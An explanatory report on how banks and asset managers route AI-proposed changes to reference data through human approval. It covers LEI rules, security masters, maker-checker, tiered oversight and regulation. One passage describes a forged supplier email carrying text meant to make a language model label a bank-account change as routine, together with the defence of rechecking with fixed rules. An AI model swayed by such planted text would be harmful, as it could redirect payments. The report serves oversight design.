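# Human approval of AI-proposed changes to financial reference data

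## What financial reference data is and how a change to it is approved

Financial reference data consists of standing facts that banks, funds, exchanges and regulators look up when they trade, pay, value or report, such as the code that identifies a share, a company's legal name, or the bank account a trading partner uses. Many processes read these facts, but few create them. An institution keeps facts about the securities it handles in a central database called a security master. The approved record, known in the industry as the golden copy, is the version of a record that other systems may use.

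Standing facts change when companies merge, rename themselves, move their bank accounts or leave stock exchanges. Staff and rule-based software have long updated the record to match, and AI systems, mostly large language models, now propose changes as well. *AI for data quality control catches on at institutions* (Mintori and Malakian, November 2026) reported that data executives at banks and asset managers were working on projects to use AI in this way. Each institution has to decide which proposals enter the approved record as automatic updates, with no person deciding on them, and which stop at an approval checkpoint, where a named person accepts, corrects or rejects them.

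### Reference data and transaction data

A transaction record describes one event, such as a fund buying 5,000 shares at 10:42 for £3.10 each. The systems that handle the trade use a code to look up the remaining details in reference data. An error in a reference data entry affects every trade that uses it, whereas an error in the quantity affects only one trade.

EU law relies on the same link. The regulation on instrument reference data, published on EUR-Lex, requires trading venues to identify each instrument by its International Securities Identification Number (ISIN), so that its reference data matches the transaction reports. Venues send this data to regulators every day. According to the London Stock Exchange Group's explainer *MiFIR Reference Data Reporting Regulation*, the purpose is to let regulators interpret the transaction reports consistently.

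| Kind of reference data | Example field | A process that looks it up |
|---|---|---|
| Security | ISIN | Matching a trade to the right share |
| Legal entity | Legal entity identifier, a code for one company within a group | Naming buyer and seller in a regulatory report |
| Price | Closing price | Valuing a fund |
| Corporate action | Record date, which fixes who receives a dividend | Paying the dividend |
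| Settlement instruction | A counterparty's account number | Sending cash or securities after a trade |

A corporate action is an event such as a dividend, split, merger or delisting that changes a security or the rights of its holders. Prices are a borderline case because they change daily and some definitions class them as market data. But a stored closing price is similar to the other fields here in that many systems read it and few produce it.

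Soon after the 2008 financial crisis, Gross, a European Central Bank statistician, described reference data in *Micro-data as a necessary infrastructure* as usually public, largely stable and non-sensitive. That description fits an ISIN better than a bank account number. Wolf & Company, which advises banks, treats changes to customer records as a separate risk from payments. Its example is a changed phone number, which can defeat a call-back, in which the bank rings the customer to confirm a request.

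### What AI adds to rule-based feeds

Automatic updating is much older than language models. Gross describes the ECB's securities database as holding about seven million instruments and drawing on several commercial vendors whose coverage overlapped. When vendors supplied different values for the same field, an algorithm picked one without any person involved. The database received two million prices a day, too many for people to make these choices by hand.

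Such rules select among values already in fields and cannot go back to the source document. Gross saw this as the main weakness of the whole practice, because if three vendors give three different values, a fourth vendor cannot settle which is right. Only the original source, such as the prospectus, can. Going back to the source was expensive, and one large European clearing house employed well over 100 people to read prospectuses.

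With language models, that reading takes little effort. Asset Servicing Times' *Can AI really understand corporate actions?*, a trade-press feature of July 2026, says that, unlike earlier automation, they can extract facts from legal notices and emails that follow no fixed format. They can also help when vendors interpret the same event differently, because a model can read the notice itself and propose a value along with the passage that supports it.

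A language model also makes different errors from a faulty feed. The feed often produces a blank field or a code that matches nothing, while the model can produce a complete, well-formed record that is wrong. *DELISTBENCH* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding delisting announcements and warned that "fluent output is not necessarily database-ready". A model may find the right company but the wrong listing, treat a later event as having already happened, or give a plausible date that its own citations do not support.

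### The path of one change

Tarn Valley Foods, an invented company, has shares that trade in London and, through a second listing, in Frankfurt. On 2 February the London exchange warns the company that its accounts are late. On 9 March the exchange announces that it will remove the shares. The last day of trading in London is 17 April, and the removal takes effect on 20 April. An asset manager that holds the shares must change the status of the London listing in its security master, along with the dates and the reason. The Frankfurt listing stays as it is.

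The change begins with a source notice, here the exchange's announcement of 9 March. *Revolutionizing the Power of Corporate Actions Data*, by DTCC, which runs the main US securities depository, describes how corporate-action information still starts out in PDFs, faxes and other unstructured documents. The asset manager may also hear of the event more than once. DTCC's *Data in Motion* gives the example of a manager whose custodian banks, the banks that hold its securities, each send a slightly different account of the same event.

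An AI system reads the notice and drafts a proposed change, which gives new values, not yet in the approved record, for one or more fields. In the format Yao and colleagues used, the system receives the issuer, the security, the trading venue and a cutoff date. It returns a status (yes, no or unknown), the date of the formal announcement, a reason, the evidence for each claim and a statement of its uncertainty. They count only an exchange's formal decision as a delisting announcement, not a warning, a suspension or a last trading day. For Tarn Valley, the announcement date is therefore 9 March. The other three dates are wrong, though each could appear in a genuine document about the case.

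Software then runs format and consistency checks. It can confirm that a date field contains a date, that the last trading day does not fall before the announcement, and that the listing exists. The ISIN does little to confirm the listing, since the London and Frankfurt listings share one. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026), which covers the filings in which US companies announce major events, uses a check better suited to language models, requiring each label to come with a word-for-word quotation from the filing. Chainlink, a blockchain data company, describes another method in *Establishing a Unified Standard for Asset Servicing* (2025), its report on a pilot with Swift, DTCC, Euroclear and other institutions. Several models extracted data from the same notice, and software compared their answers field by field.

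These checks do little to catch misreadings of the source. A proposal that wrongly gives 17 April as the announcement date is well formed and may be supported by a real quotation, and three models may agree with it because they misread the notice in the same way. Yao and colleagues sorted 3,750 wrong records by cause and found that only 14 were unusable as data.

After the checks, routing determines which proposed changes go to a person for review. *FinReporting* (2026), a system that extracts items from companies' annual filings, sends a field to a person when a fixed rule and a language model used as a verifier give conflicting results, or when the evidence is insufficient. An institution can also route by tolerance, the largest difference from an expected value that a check allows without review. A tolerance usually reflects a view of materiality, which is whether an error is large or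 consequential enough to change a decision, a reported figure or what someone is owed. A routing rule's performance can be described by its coverage, the share of proposed changes it accepts automatically, and its accepted error rate, the share of those accepted changes that are wrong.

If the Tarn Valley proposal goes to a person, an analyst compares the proposed values with the notice and decides whether to approve them. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers detect out of those they are shown. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough, lowers this rate. In the Chainlink pilot, staff at regulated institutions reviewed the extracted fields on a web page and signed them digitally, which changed the record from "unconfirmed" to "confirmed". Chainlink reports 100% accuracy for records that these reviewers had confirmed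 and other participants had completed, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of the models alone.

Once the analyst approves, the security master publishes the new record to the trading, accounting, settlement and reporting systems that depend on it.

If the record later proves wrong, someone must restore the right value and then do the harder job of finding every valuation, instruction and report that used the wrong one. Yao and colleagues advise institutions to record where each value came from and to prevent silent overwrites, in which a new value replaces an old one and leaves no trace of it. *Market Watch 81* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists poor record keeping among the things that stop firms from correcting past transactions after they discover an error.

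### Maker-checker

The approval step in this path comes from an older control called maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle, under which whoever enters a change may not approve it. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* adds that the second person must be independent and competent, and that the rule mainly targets mistakes in routine work and fraud by insiders. Official use of the term "four-eyes principle" is broad, and the Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* applies it to segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. The common idea is to divide responsibility. Massachusetts Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?*, for example, warns against having one person create, approve and reconcile the same transaction.

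When an AI system is the maker, fewer people read the notice behind a change. Two people had read the Tarn Valley delisting notice when one analyst entered the change and another approved it, but if a model drafts the change, only the approving analyst has read the notice. If that analyst also ran the model, it is doubtful whether anyone independent has reviewed the change.

### How one wrong field spreads

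Suppose the asset manager's record shows the London listing as ended on 2 February, the date of the warning. Systems that use this record may then produce errors even though they work as designed. The accounting system may stop taking the London closing price and carry the shares at an old or estimated value. That value goes into the fund's net asset value, which is its assets less its debts. Net asset value is usually stated per share, and investors buy and sell the fund at that price. The settlement system may hold up a genuine sale because the security appears inactive. The reporting system may leave the sale out of the report to the regulator.

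The spread extends beyond one institution. In DTCC's *Taking Corporate Action* (2025), Tim Lind, who runs the company's data services, says that the record of a single event turns into millions of downstream messages, and that the same data reaches trading desks, securities lending, portfolio valuation and index management.

In its *Final Notice* (2019), the FCA fined the Swiss bank UBS £27.6 million over about 135.8 million transaction reports that were missing, inaccurate or should never have been sent. They equalled roughly 7.5% of all the reports the bank submitted over the period, and they came from 42 errors that lasted 61 months on average. Most of the volume came from faulty software logic and badly managed system changes. But the FCA attributes eleven of the errors, which affected about 19.9 million reports, solely to static data (another name for reference data) on clients and counterparties.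 In one of them, an incorrect identifier code for a single outside firm produced 34,055 wrong reports in about two years. The FCA found no loss to consumers or investors, but the errors made its monitoring for market abuse less reliable.

### Four outcomes

The most obvious failure is accepting a wrong change. For example, the model mistakes the February warning for a delisting, and the delisting is entered in the record. Approval checkpoints exist to prevent this.

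A reviewer can also reject a correct change. On 10 March an analyst sees that Tarn Valley still trades in London, concludes that the model has made a mistake, and rejects the proposal. The outdated value stays in place, so downstream systems use incorrect data.

Human approval cannot catch a needed change that nobody proposes. If the AI system misses the exchange's notice, the reviewer has nothing to examine. One of the UBS errors seems to have come from a record that was not updated, though the FCA describes it only briefly. After the clearing arrangements for an exchange changed, the bank went on reporting an incorrect code for the central counterparty, the body that stands between buyer and seller. It sent 3,847,201 incorrect reports over nearly six years. In corporate actions, a missed change can harm investors directly. Mike Wood of the technology firm Broadridge, speaking to Asset Servicing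 Times (2024), gave the examples of missed election deadlines (the dates by which holders must choose among the options in an offer) and of clients who never heard about an event in which they had a choice.

Finally, a correct change can come too late. If the correct Tarn Valley proposal sits in a queue until 20 April, a portfolio manager who relies on the record will have lost the chance to sell in London. Even now, confirmed corporate-action data usually arrives 24 to 48 hours after the announcement, according to Chainlink, which sells a faster alternative. Vendors supply preliminary data sooner, but without full assurance that it is correct.

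An approval checkpoint addresses only the risk of accepting a wrong change. It does nothing about needed changes that nobody proposed, and it can make wrongful rejection and delay worse, because each correct proposal sent for review has to wait and may be rejected. If 30 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the institution reviews them all, the 970 correct ones must also wait for review.

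## Which changes are applied automatically today and which wait for approval

Institutions set rules in advance for which fields, sources and events require human approval, so that people don't have to review every change. The legal entity identifier system publishes its rules in unusual detail, but banks and asset managers seldom publish theirs for security masters, corporate actions or payment details. Outsiders therefore know more about the common designs than about any one institution's practice.

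### The legal entity identifier system

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for one company, fund or other organisation. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system, and 40 issuers maintain its 3.4 million records, according to GLEIF's August *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026).

Each organisation supplies its own name, address, legal form and parent companies, but it cannot publish a change by itself. GLEIF's *State Transition and Validation Rules for Common Data File formats* (2025) require the LEI issuer to check new and changed values against a public source, usually the national business register. If no public source has the information, the issuer may rely on the organisation's own documents. The issuer then labels the record fully corroborated, partially corroborated or entity-supplied only. Users of the data can set stricter rules.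 For example, *Verification of name, address, and identifier* sets rules for certificate authorities, which vouch for identities online. They may use an LEI only if the record is fully corroborated and both the code and the organisation are active.

The validation rules make the issuer responsible for checking the data but do not specify whether a person or software does it. France's statistics office, INSEE, runs both the national business register and an LEI issuer. Its *LEI France* advertises automatic verification of company details against that register.

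Information about parent companies needs stronger evidence. The issuer must use consolidated accounts, regulatory filings or other official documents, and may not use commercial databases compiled from other sources. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report Q2 2026* (2026) lists 87.9% of records as fully corroborated for basic details such as name and address, but only 51.2% of links to a direct parent. The evidence requirement does not apply to most organisations, because 89% report that they have no direct parent under the accounting definition. Issuers can record that statement without validating it, but they must respond if someone challenges it.

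The organisation, the issuer or an outsider can start a change to a legal entity identifier (LEI) record. A person changing a record at the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK), which issues LEIs in the Netherlands, logs in through DigiD to confirm their identity. RapidLEI, another issuer, may start a change itself when a business register changes. It emails the organisation, which reviews the new values and approves them online. The organisation signs paperwork only if its name or number changes.

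Anyone may dispute a record and submit evidence through a procedure called a challenge, according to GLEIF's *Challenge LEI and vLEI Data*. Software blocks proposals that contradict themselves or would make the record invalid, and a captcha keeps out automated entries. The issuer then investigates, consults the organisation if necessary and updates the record if an authoritative source supports the change. It aims to finish within ten business days. A challenger who disagrees with the result has 28 days to resubmit, according to *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (Manolova, 2026), a series by GLEIF's head of data quality.

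Machines can submit challenges in bulk only after GLEIF has reviewed the applicant and the intended use, partly to avoid overwhelming issuers. In an earlier post in the same series, Manolova (2025) reported that GLEIF's own automated feeds produced 51,182 requests between January 2024 and April 2025, and that 62.42% of those closed had led to an update. In a narrower exercise that compared names and addresses with the UK company register, issuers accepted 1,598 of 1,717 closed challenges (93%). These are the closest published figures to an acceptance rate for machine-proposed changes in this system, but they do not measure accuracy, because a correct challenge can also close without an update if the issuer has already made the change or finds no source to confirm it.

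In August 2026, issuers closed 3,990 challenges of all kinds in an average of five days, and 2,750 of them (69%) led to an update. In June 2025, the share was 63% and the average time was 14 days, according to GLEIF (2025). GLEIF's publicity for August puts the share at around 80%, but that figure leaves out bulk and data-feed challenges, according to a note in GLEIF's *After the Challenge*.

The system's average quality score, 99.99 out of 100, measures whether records comply with the rules, not whether they are up to date. GLEIF's *You can only manage what you measure* describes the underlying checks as "If X then Y" tests. A company's previous address can pass such a test if it is complete and in the right format. In the month of that score, 1,195,418 records, about 35% of the total, had lapsed, meaning their yearly validation was overdue.

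At the end of November 2025, GLEIF reported that recent events such as mergers and name changes had reached the data in 1.6 days on average. That average covered only events that had taken effect since 1 November, so it could not include an event that took two months to appear.

### Security masters fed by several vendors

Many security masters choose among vendors' values for the same field by source ranking, which takes the value from the highest-ranked source that has one. OpenCorporates, an open database of companies, ranks sources in a similar way when it combines two French datasets. Its *Institut National de la Statistique et des Études Économiques (INSEE)* explains that it prefers the INSEE version wherever a company appears in both, because it found that data to be better. It still needs the second dataset because INSEE's open data did not initially include companies that had already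 dissolved.

GBLT, a Dutch tax office, takes company data only from the national trade register, as all Dutch government organisations must. A company that changes its name in the register does not have to tell GBLT separately.

Security masters usually rank sources by field, since a vendor with good bond data may be slow to report delistings. They can also accept a value automatically if two or three sources match and send it to an analyst if the sources conflict. Prices can count as matching if they fall within a set tolerance of each other.

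Rules that rank sources and rules that look for agreement among them can give opposite results. On 10 March, the day after the London exchange announces the Tarn Valley delisting, the exchange's feed shows the delisting but two vendors' feeds do not. A rule that ranks the exchange first updates the record. A majority vote among the three sources keeps the old value, and a rule that requires all three to agree sends the case to an analyst.

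The analyst can then enter a value by hand, called a manual override. The system has to lock that value, or the next morning's feed will replace it. But the lock also blocks later corrections. If the analyst wrongly marks the listing as active, the record stays wrong even if the two vendors report the correct status the next day. An expiry date on each override limits this problem, as does a new alert whenever a source changes its value for a locked field.

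### Corporate-action records

Holders have no choice in a mandatory event, such as a cash dividend or a share split. In an elective event, such as an offer to buy their shares, each holder decides whether to take part. Some events mix the two, such as a dividend paid in cash unless the holder asks for shares.

A common design is to apply mandatory events automatically when sources agree on the dates and rates, and to send elective ones to a person. Elective records are harder to write because they must list the options, the deadline and the default for holders who do not reply. Asset Servicing Times notes that when vendors read an event differently, operations staff must decide which reading is correct before an instruction reaches a client, and that a misread option or payment date can cost money immediately. Du Chenne (2026), in *Fullam*, also describes the daily manual intervention that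 unstructured data still requires.

Whether holders have a choice is a poor guide to how much damage an error can do. Suppose Tarn Valley had merged every ten of its shares into one, which is a mandatory event. A fund with 10,000 shares should then hold 1,000, worth £20,000 at a new price of £20 each. If the record has the ratio backwards, the fund appears to hold 100,000 shares worth £2 million. A rule that applies all mandatory events automatically and sends optional ones to a person would let this error through, yet would make someone review an optional dividend on a share that none of the institution's clients own.

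### Settlement instructions and supplier bank details

In the usual design, every new bank account number waits for maker-checker approval. Someone also calls the counterparty or supplier to confirm it before the first payment. The caller must use a telephone number that was on file before the request arrived, because a forged request could include a false one.

The call to the supplier and the second approval address different risks. A second employee can spot a mistyped digit or a colleague's fraud, but if both employees rely on the same forged letter, the second approval adds no evidence that the letter is genuine. The call adds that evidence, but the caller may still miss a wrong digit if the supplier only confirms that it has changed banks and doesn't read out the account number.

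Amazon Web Services' guidance for AI agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, similarly lists financial transactions among the operations that need stricter approval, which can include "out-of-band" approval through a separate channel.

### Six criteria and where they fail

The rules in these four systems depend on six features of a change: the kind of field, the authority of the source, agreement between sources, reversibility, the number of systems affected and exposure to fraud. Each feature leads to the wrong decision in some ordinary cases.

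Rules based on the type of field can be quite fine-grained. According to KVK's *Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)*, the Dutch issuer usually updates an organisation's billing address automatically after a reported move, but not if the organisation has registered separate postal and visiting addresses, because a new visiting address does not show that its post should go elsewhere. These rules fail when a minor field protects an important one. For example, a supplier's telephone number protects its bank account when staff call that number to confirm a change of bank details.

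An authoritative source can be out of date. If a company moves in May but doesn't notify the business register until July, the register will have the old address for two months. During that time, a system that ranks the register above the company's own letter will reject a correct change of address.

Agreement between sources is weak evidence when they copy from one another. Three vendors that buy data from the same supplier will repeat the same misprint, and a rule that checks for matching values will accept it. GLEIF avoids this by not accepting compiled databases as proof of a parent company, but its approach requires finding and reading the original accounts.

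Reversibility is probably the easiest criterion to misapply, because almost any change to a database field can be reversed. An institution can restore an old account number in seconds, but it may not recover a payment sent to the wrong account. Similarly, a client who missed an offer because their record showed the wrong deadline cannot accept it after it expires. The test should therefore cover what people and systems can do with a wrong value before anyone corrects it.

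Counting the systems a change affects helps to find fields whose errors spread. For example, an LEI's status affects reporting under several trade-reporting regimes. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, a party reporting a new transaction under these regimes cannot use a lapsed LEI for itself, although it can still report a counterparty whose LEI has lapsed. But the count doesn't measure the loss in each system. An error in a supplier's account number may reach only one payment system and still cause the largest loss of the year, while a missing accent in a company name may reach fifty systems and cause little loss because they all match records by code.

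Fraud checks can delay legitimate changes. When two banks merge, hundreds of suppliers may receive new account numbers on the same day. If each change needs a separate call, some payments will go to closed accounts and be returned. An institution could instead confirm the merger and the conversion table directly with the bank, then use the table to check that each new number corresponds to the old one.

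How authoritative the sources are and whether they agree mainly indicate how likely a change is to be wrong, while reversibility and the number of systems affected indicate how much harm it could do. The kind of field and exposure to fraud affect both. Considering only likelihood would let disastrous errors from good sources through without review, while considering only harm would make people review changes that are almost certainly right.

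### The three-tier design for AI agents

Guidance for AI agents, systems that can act as well as answer questions, now combines several of these criteria. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone. It carries out medium-risk actions and notifies an operator. It needs a person's explicit approval before it takes high-risk or irreversible actions.

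The tiers could sort changes to reference data as follows.

| Proposed change | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing postcode for an address confirmed by the register | Act | Follows from the address and is easy to correct |
| New company name already in the register | Act and notify | Strong source, but many documents use the name |
| Tarn Valley's London delisting | Wait for approval | A wrong delisting could stop a sale or distort a valuation |
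| New bank account for a supplier | Wait for approval and a call-back | The institution may not recover a misdirected payment |

In this design, software first filters out actions that break set policies. The reviewer of a high-risk action receives a description of it, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a record of the agent's past actions. The system logs who decided, when and why. Some institutions are also legally required to keep such records or to involve a person.

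The software that assigns the tiers can be manipulated. For example, a forged supplier email might contain text designed to make a language model classify the change as routine. AWS therefore advises using fixed rules for the final classification. The rules can take a model's assessment as an optional input, but they should recheck it.

The two AWS documents differ on which changes an agent may make without approval. The three-tier guidance would let an agent make low-risk, reversible changes alone. The security guidance allows only read-only operations to proceed without review and calls for one reviewer even for low-risk changes to data. An institution that followed the security guidance strictly would therefore send every proposed update to a person.

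With a standing approval, a reviewer approves a narrow pattern once, such as taking the record dates of London-listed shares from the exchange's feed, and later changes that fit the pattern are applied without another review. AWS warns against open-ended approvals, such as one for all corporate actions, and recommends that institutions be able to audit and revoke each standing approval. Source ranking in a security master already works much like this, because someone approved the ranking and nobody approves the individual values that follow from it.

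An approval request may also go unanswered. AWS suggests sending it to a second reviewer and, if that fails, using a safe fallback, usually blocking the action. Blocking makes sense for a payment, but blocking a change to reference data leaves the old value in use. Marking the record as having a pending change would at least alert people who rely on it.

### Alternatives to prior approval

An institution can accept a change now and let it take effect later. This suits Tarn Valley's delisting, which happens six weeks after the announcement. The security master can store the future date at once, warn portfolio managers and give an analyst time to object. The LEI format supports a similar arrangement, with separate dates for when an event takes legal effect and when the issuer recorded it. For bank details, an institution could hold the first payment to a new account for a few days. Delay does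 not help if a change took effect before the notice arrived.

Another option is to notify the people concerned and treat silence as consent. The LEI system does this when an organisation moves its record to a new issuer. The new issuer sends the old one evidence that the person asking has authority to request the transfer, and the old issuer contacts the organisation to confirm. If the organisation doesn't reply within a set time, the old issuer must accept the transfer. This keeps an unresponsive contact from blocking a legitimate request, but it protects only organisations that read their messages. Contact details may well be out of date for some of the 1.2 million lapsed records.

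An organisation may also be notified after its data has changed. RapidLEI asks for the organisation's approval when it starts a change itself. But according to its *How to challenge LEI Reference Data*, when RapidLEI upholds an outsider's challenge, it informs the organisation that changes have been made. Users of Dutch business register data can subscribe to the kinds of change they want to hear about, and KVK alerts them when one occurs. They then retrieve the new data separately, so they can check it before changing their own records.

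Finally, an institution can apply changes automatically, check a random sample afterwards and reverse the errors it finds. Suppose software applies 5,000 changes in a month and 2% of them are wrong. A random sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.98^100), so a reviewer who recognises every error will probably discover the problem. But the sample will contain only about two of the 100 wrong records. If the accepted error rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing any error falls to about 10%. Sampling is therefore better for detecting a faulty rule than for finding each bad record. The sample also has to be random, which rules out using LEI challenges because outsiders tend to challenge the records they happen to use.

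Reversing a change, or rollback, requires a history of earlier values. When an LEI issuer records an event that did not happen, GLEIF's rules require it to keep the mistaken entry and add a second one that cancels it. In GLEIF's example, an issuer wrongly records a company's dissolution on 23 January and cancels the entry on 25 January, which returns the company's LEI to normal status. A bank that copied the record on 24 January would still show the company as dissolved until it fetched the correction.

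## What financial regulators require of human approval

The main American, Singaporean, European and international texts on AI and data controls do not require a person to approve each change to reference data. They make institutions responsible for their data and largely let them decide which changes a person must review. Several texts set conditions for the review, such as the competence of the reviewer or the records an institution keeps.

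### Model guidance for American banks

From 2011, American banks tested and monitored their models under guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes deterministic rule-based software not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving".

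Most of the software that changes reference data therefore falls outside the guidance. Source ranking is deterministic, and a language model that reads a delisting notice is generative. A statistical model that flags unusual prices as possible errors is probably covered, although it doesn't propose new values.

Although the guidance excludes language models, the regulators wrote in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide the controls on any tool the guidance leaves out. Each bank must therefore decide for itself whether an AI-drafted change needs an approval checkpoint. The regulators also promised a public request for information on AI, but neither the guidance nor the Federal Reserve's covering letter gives a date. The request would collect comments but would not itself create a duty.

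Regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow SR 26-2, even for the models it covers. They may still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A bank could still choose to apply parts of the guidance to a language model. One useful part is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. It concerns the model as a whole, so an expert might test the AI system on 500 old delisting notices without approving any individual delisting.

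Another is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened. The Federal Reserve and its partners add that this comparison also helps to assess expert judgement where a model's design relies heavily on it. Although SR 26-2 does not call for it, an asset manager could extend the idea to its analysts by comparing the changes they approved with the exchange's notices and counting the wrong ones.

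### Internal controls over financial reporting

The Securities Exchange Act requires companies listed in the United States to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation is a standing policy, and a specific one is a decision on a single case. The Act does not mention reference data, but a wrong price or share ratio can cause a company to misstate its accounts, so a company that relies on a security master will usually need controls over changes to it. Because the Act accepts standing policies for transactions, it probably does not require a person to approve every data change.

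Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also examine them. Most companies use a framework from COSO, a group of accounting and auditing associations. Under this framework, companies should separate incompatible duties, such as entering and approving a change, but can use other controls where separation is impractical. Maker-checker is therefore a normal way to comply, but not the only one.

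Audit rules come closer than any of the AI texts to requiring a test of the reviewer. Under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, the auditor must find out whether a control works as designed and whether the person who performs it has the necessary authority and competence. In a 2013 practice alert, PCAOB staff warned that a sign-off alone provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. Auditors should look at what the reviewer did, including how they investigated differences from expected values.

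An audit can still miss a reviewer who approves proposed changes without reading them. If an analyst approves 400 changes this way in a quarter and 12 are wrong, an auditor who checks a random 25 against the source notices has about a 46% chance of drawing none of the wrong ones, and every approval in the sample would look sound. The auditor could learn more by asking how the analyst reached each decision, or by checking whether the analyst had ever rejected a change.

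PCAOB standards are more lenient about fully automated controls because software does not make errors from fatigue or distraction. An auditor can rely on an earlier test of such a control if the program has not changed since and the company has good controls over program changes. This approach suits source ranking better than it suits a language model, because a vendor may update the model and the same model may interpret the same notice in two ways.

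### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, including the generative systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS expects institutions to assign clear accountability, manage AI risks from development to retirement, manage the risks of third-party AI, and scale these measures to the risk.

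Benicia Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026) reports that boards and senior management must oversee AI risks and decide how much of that risk the institution will accept. Institutions are also accountable for the AI used in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). An asset manager that licenses a vendor's model to draft corporate-action records would therefore remain accountable for the model. Its accountability is less obvious when a data vendor uses AI internally and delivers only the finished feed.

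MAS gave more detail on human reviewers in the draft it published in November 2025. According to *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026), a summary of the draft by the legal-technology company Lexplosion Solutions, MAS would expect human oversight to take account of automation bias and decision fatigue. It would also expect institutions to document interventions and have processes for reviewing them. Decision fatigue matters in a queue of hundreds of near-identical changes, where an analyst who starts out reading carefully may barely read the last notice.

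Institutions can adopt the final guidelines in stages. Tan reports that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* lists the draft's topics as oversight, risk systems, life-cycle controls, and capability. If the final sections keep that order, the expectations about human reviewers fall under life-cycle controls in Section 5, and institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet them.

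The draft also linked human review to how strictly an institution must control an AI system. Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, a legal guide, describes a materiality rating based on the impact of a failure, the system's complexity, and reliance, which depends on how much people take part in or oversee the process. This rating applies to the whole AI system, although data teams usually use "materiality" to describe a single error.

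Under such a rating, an AI system should score lower on reliance if an analyst must approve all its proposals than if it has direct access to the approved record. That makes sense if the analyst catches errors. But an analyst who approves almost everything unread would also lower the rating, which might lead to looser controls even though the data is no safer. To prevent this, an institution would need to know what share of errors the analyst catches before giving credit for the review.

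### The white paper on AI agents

On 3 July 2026, three months before the final guidelines, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). According to Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, its premise is that AI agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene in practice. Checks therefore have to run while the agent works and keep it within mandates, policies and risk limits that people set beforehand.

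Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a framework for how an institution authorises an AI agent's actions, how it brings in human oversight, and what it records at each decision. The institution makes this assessment before the agent acts. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the records support later review, accountability and repair when the result differs from what the institution intended.

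In a security master, the mandate might let an agent fill in missing postcodes and the dates of ordinary cash dividends. A proposal to mark Tarn Valley's London listing as ended would fall outside the mandate and go to an analyst before anything changed. The record would show the notice the agent read, the limit that stopped the agent and the analyst's decision. If the delisting date later proved wrong, staff could see whether the agent had misread the notice or the analyst had changed a correct date.

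Companies have already applied the framework to payments and treasury work, document review in wealth management, and drafting material for clients. Allen & Gledhill's list of uses does not include reference data. The closest use is payments, where agents carry out routine transactions on their own within set mandates.

Fintech News Singapore notes that SAFR is for agents that can act on their own, not systems that only make recommendations for people to review. It is therefore not mainly meant for an AI system that drafts every change for an analyst's approval, but it becomes relevant once the institution lets that system update even minor fields automatically. But Baker McKenzie stresses that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether institutions need more guidance on agents.

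### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight in more detail than SR 26-2. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

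Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on, as it does when an analyst reviews AI-drafted changes. But the article does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require anyone to measure that share. An institution could train its analysts about automation bias and still not know how often they approve wrong proposals.

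The article is unlikely to apply to maintaining reference data, because it covers only high-risk systems. The only financial uses the Act lists as high-risk are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A system that updates the status of a share does neither. A bank would have to be more careful with a system that both scored customers for loans and corrected their details, because the scoring would count as high-risk.

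Institutions that do run high-risk systems also have more time to comply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the start of the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law is now 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The AI Act requires a form of the four-eyes principle only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some policing, migration and border uses can be exempt.

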